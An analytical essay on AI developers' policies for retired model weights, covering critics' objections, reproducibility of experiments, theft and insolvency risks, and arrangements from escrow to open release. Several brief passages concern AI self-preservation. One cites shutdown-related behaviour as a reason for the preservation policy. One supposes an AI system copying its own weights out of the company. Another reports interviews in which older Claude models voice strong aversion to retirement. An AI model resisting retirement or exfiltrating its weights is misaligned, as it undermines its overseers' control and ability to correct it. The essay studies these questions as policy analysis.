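Reactions to the November announcement ranged from approval to the view that Anthropic should be free to destroy a model. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström describes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz as enthusiastic about the promise but wanting Anthropic to do more. Häggström accepts the research argument, understands the commercial case for keeping models that users like, and thinks the welfare argument warrants some precaution.

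He rejects the argument from shutdown behaviour. If a company adopts a policy because an AI might otherwise do something dangerous, he argues, it should never have built and deployed that AI. This is persuasive as a rule for what to build, but less helpful to a company that has already deployed such a model, especially when the policy costs only as much as a hard drive.

Häggström's main objection is that a company may need to delete a model. He imagines Anthropic discovering after release that a model is extremely dangerous, for instance because it can help build biological weapons. If Anthropic keeps the weights, someone could steal them, or an AI system could copy them out of the company. Häggström thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to keep them.

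The constitution's exception for "extreme cases" may answer Häggström, although its only example is a legal duty. But a broad exception would weaken the first reason for the promise, because it would most likely apply to dangerous models, which are the ones Anthropic most wants to reassure. Deletion is also less useful than it seems, because it works only if the company finds every copy, including backups and any on its cloud partners' machines. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested, as a compromise, keeping the weights offline in a secure facility for a limited time so that researchers can study what went wrong.

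Other critics think the promise is too weak. Tessera and Janus, who run Anima Labs, a small research group that studies language models' behaviour and preferences, argue in *On Deprecations* (2025) that companies should stop retiring models until they have found better ways to handle retirement. In their view, storing a model's weights makes it possible to use the model again but doesn't preserve the relationships and working habits that people had built around it. They also object that a company may never bring a stored model back, in which case the retirement is in practice permanent.

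This is a fair criticism of the promise as a benefit to users. It is a weaker argument that retirement is irreversible, since a company that has the weights can still bring the model back. Tessera and Janus also propose a more modest rule, that companies retire a model only when demand is too low to cover its costs. They say that Sonnet 3.6 was still more popular than many newer models on OpenRouter when Anthropic deprecated it. Such a rule would help customers, who could tell from a model's popularity how safe it was to depend on.

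Anima Labs also ran 630 interviews of its own with 14 Claude models, varying the interviewer and the tone. Starlight (2026), writing for the group in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, says that many models, especially older Claude models, express strong aversion to their retirement, while newer ones express much less. Starlight suspects that newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

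Models may give calmer answers about retirement simply because they were trained to. Anthropic says that reducing the bad behaviour partly means training models to respond to retirement more positively. Interviews can't show whether such training changes a model's preferences or only how it talks about them. Interview results also depend heavily on who asks, as Tessera and Janus argue about Anthropic's interviews, and Anthropic concedes that context can bias the answers. The same doubt applies to interviews by people who think retirement is wrong.

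The Decoder criticizes the welfare language from the opposite side. Vulnerable people already tend to believe that chatbots are conscious, and The Decoder argues that Anthropic encourages them for publicity by officially discussing a model's wellbeing and publishing a newsletter in its name. It notes that doctors linked GPT-4o to psychotic episodes. This is a reasonable objection to the interviews and essays, but it doesn't apply to storing the weights, which Anthropic could justify by their research value alone.

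### Repeating an experiment on stored weights

Outsiders who want to check a published result today cannot use a retired model, whether it has been stored or deleted. Anthropic's staff can still run a stored model and compare an old Claude with a new one, but outsiders have to take their word for the result. Unlike deletion, storage makes the loss of access temporary, although nobody outside the company knows how long it will last.

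Even if Anthropic brought a model back, researchers might not be able to repeat an old experiment exactly. Anthropic's promise covers the weights but not the serving stack, and a revived model would probably run on different chips with different software. Its old safeguard classifiers might also be gone. If the API no longer accepted a temperature setting, as is already the case for Anthropic's newest version, researchers couldn't recreate their original settings.

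Researchers can save many of a model's answers before it is retired. If the model returns, they can send the same prompts again and test whether the new answers differ from the old ones by more than the usual random variation. A provider could make this comparison easier by storing a set of standard prompts and answers with the weights, which would cost almost nothing. Anthropic hasn't said that it does this.

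A provider could also run experiments for outsiders without giving them access to the retired model. Researchers would submit prompts, and every few months the provider would load the model, run all the prompts together and return the answers. This would work for most published studies, which send a fixed list of questions, but it would work badly for jailbreak research, where each attempt depends on the last reply.

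The company would still have to maintain the software. A program that runs a 2024 model on 2024 chips may not work on the chips of 2030, and the engineers who could fix it usually have more profitable work to do. Offering the model only occasionally would therefore save most of the hardware cost but much less of the labour cost.

### If the company fails or someone steals the weights

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does. If Anthropic became insolvent, the weights would be among its most valuable assets, and whoever took charge would probably try to sell them to pay creditors. A buyer would have no obvious duty to honour a commitment made in a blog post, and could delete the old models, publish them or sell access to them with weaker safeguards. Anthropic intends to find a way to preserve them, which is welcome, but it hasn't named a custodian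 or described a legal arrangement.

Theft is a different problem. For misuse, it resembles an open release to one person, who may then publish the weights for everyone else.

Retirement should make theft of a model's weights somewhat less likely, because the weights no longer have to be on many networked machines and can stay encrypted and offline. Anthropic doesn't describe how it secures its retired weights, so it isn't clear whether it stores them this way.

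The harm from a theft also tends to shrink with time, as open-weight models catch up with the stolen one. The models Anthropic has retired so far are older and less capable than its best. But the promise also covers Claude Mythos 5, which the US government considered sensitive enough to restrict in June 2026 and which Anthropic could retire as early as June 2027. Häggström's objection will be stronger for models like that than for Claude 2.

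Giving someone else a copy of a retired model's weights is the natural precaution against the company's failure, but it can make theft more likely. If a thief has a 1% chance of breaking into any one site in a given year, keeping full copies at two sites raises the yearly chance of theft to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

Splitting the encryption key avoids most of this increase. The company can encrypt the weights and divide the key among three organisations so that any two can unlock them together. A thief who already has the encrypted file then has to break into two of the three, and the chance of that is

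3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. One organisation could also go out of business without taking the model with it. These figures are only illustrative. They assume that the break-ins are independent and that nobody keeps an unencrypted copy, which rules out running the model in the meantime.

### Arrangements between storage and open release

Providers have options for a retired model besides keeping it in storage or publishing it. The table compares the main arrangements, with storage alone as a baseline.

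| Arrangement | Misuse exposure | Re-execution by outsiders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage only | Theft only | None | Very low |
| Access by request (Opus 3 on the API) | Depends on how strictly the provider screens applicants | Possible for approved applicants | High for the number of users |
| Dedicated capacity (OpenAI, in some cases) | Low, since the customer has to negotiate a deal | Only for that customer | High, presumably paid by the customer |
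| Vetted researcher access | Low, if the provider keeps its filters and monitors use | Possible within the approved project | High, and the provider may subsidise it |
| Third-party escrow | Low, but with another site to protect | None until the custodian offers access | Low for storage, high for running the model |
| Open release | High for a capable model, and permanent | Possible for anyone with the hardware | Almost none for hosting, but the provider gives up trade secrets |

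Most of the cost of access to a retired model comes from idle chips. If the hardware for one running copy of a large model costs $25,000 a month, each request costs 2.5 cents at a million requests a month and $25 at a thousand. A provider that has people apply for access can limit how many use the model at once, so it doesn't need spare copies for busy periods, but it still has to pay for the first copy.

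Requiring users to request access may not reduce misuse much. Anthropic said it would liberally approve requests for API access to Opus 3, and anyone with a paid claude.ai subscription can use the model there. This is probably acceptable for a model from March 2024, since many newer models are more capable, but Anthropic would need stricter screening for a model near the frontier.

OpenAI's dedicated capacity suits a business that can't migrate its product in time. OpenAI's policy gives no price, minimum purchase or maximum duration. A university group that needs a few thousand answers from GPT-4 probably couldn't afford this capacity. A company that kept a model this way could use it to check only its own results, unless its contract also let outsiders send requests.

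Vetted researcher access comes closest to meeting the needs of people who repeat experiments, and Anthropic already has a way to screen them. Its External Researcher Access Program gave free API credits for AI safety work in 2025 but didn't offer non-public models. On a strict reading, that would exclude most retired models. Opus 3 was again an exception. Clark notes that Anthropic encouraged researchers to apply for access to it when it announced the model's retirement.

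Tessera and Janus suggest the same status for other retired models, with monitoring and limits on the number of requests. The drawback is that Anthropic would choose which outsiders could look for faults in its own products. Some useful work also comes from people with no institution behind them who would struggle to pass a review.

Escrow would move that decision to a custodian, who would hold the weights and release or run them only under agreed conditions, such as the company's bankruptcy. Vale's essay on the loss of AI model history found only one notable discussion of the subject, a 2024 paper by Johnson and Obradovich on new ways to retire AI systems. A reader replied that leading companies were unlikely to publish their old models, and suggested a central charitable foundation. Tessera and Janus write that Anima Labs and another group, Upward Spiral, have publicly offered to help set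 one up. No large provider is known to have accepted.

A foundation could cheaply hold a retired model's weights in escrow, but running the model would require the same expensive hardware the provider uses, as well as the provider's private software. The foundation would also need security good enough to protect the weights from governments and criminals, which few charities have. Escrow therefore makes most sense as insurance against the provider's failure, with the provider handling access for as long as it exists.

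If a company openly releases a retired model's weights, any researcher can still run the same model in ten years, whatever happens to the company. They can't repeat a test of the provider's filters, which aren't part of the weights. The release also reveals how the company designs its models, and nobody can take it back if someone later finds a dangerous use for the model.

The earlier example of an attacker's choice gives a rough test of when publishing an old snapshot is safe. The old snapshot had a usefulness of 50, while the best open-weight model had a usefulness of 40 and answered 95% of the time, for a value of 38. If the provider publishes the snapshot, attackers can remove its refusals too, raising its value to 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 and permanently improving their best result by a quarter. Once other open-weight models reach a usefulness of 50, publishing the snapshot adds nothing for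 attackers, and researchers get the model back.

To apply the test, a company would have to measure old models on dangerous tasks, subject by subject, and be confident that it hadn't missed an ability. Waiting another year delays researchers somewhat but gives outsiders longer to find such abilities while the company can still respond. Publishing a model also raises a concern for anyone who takes AI welfare seriously, since people could do whatever they liked with the published model. Anthropic's constitution lists open-weight models among the choices whose effects on AI welfare the company will try to consider.
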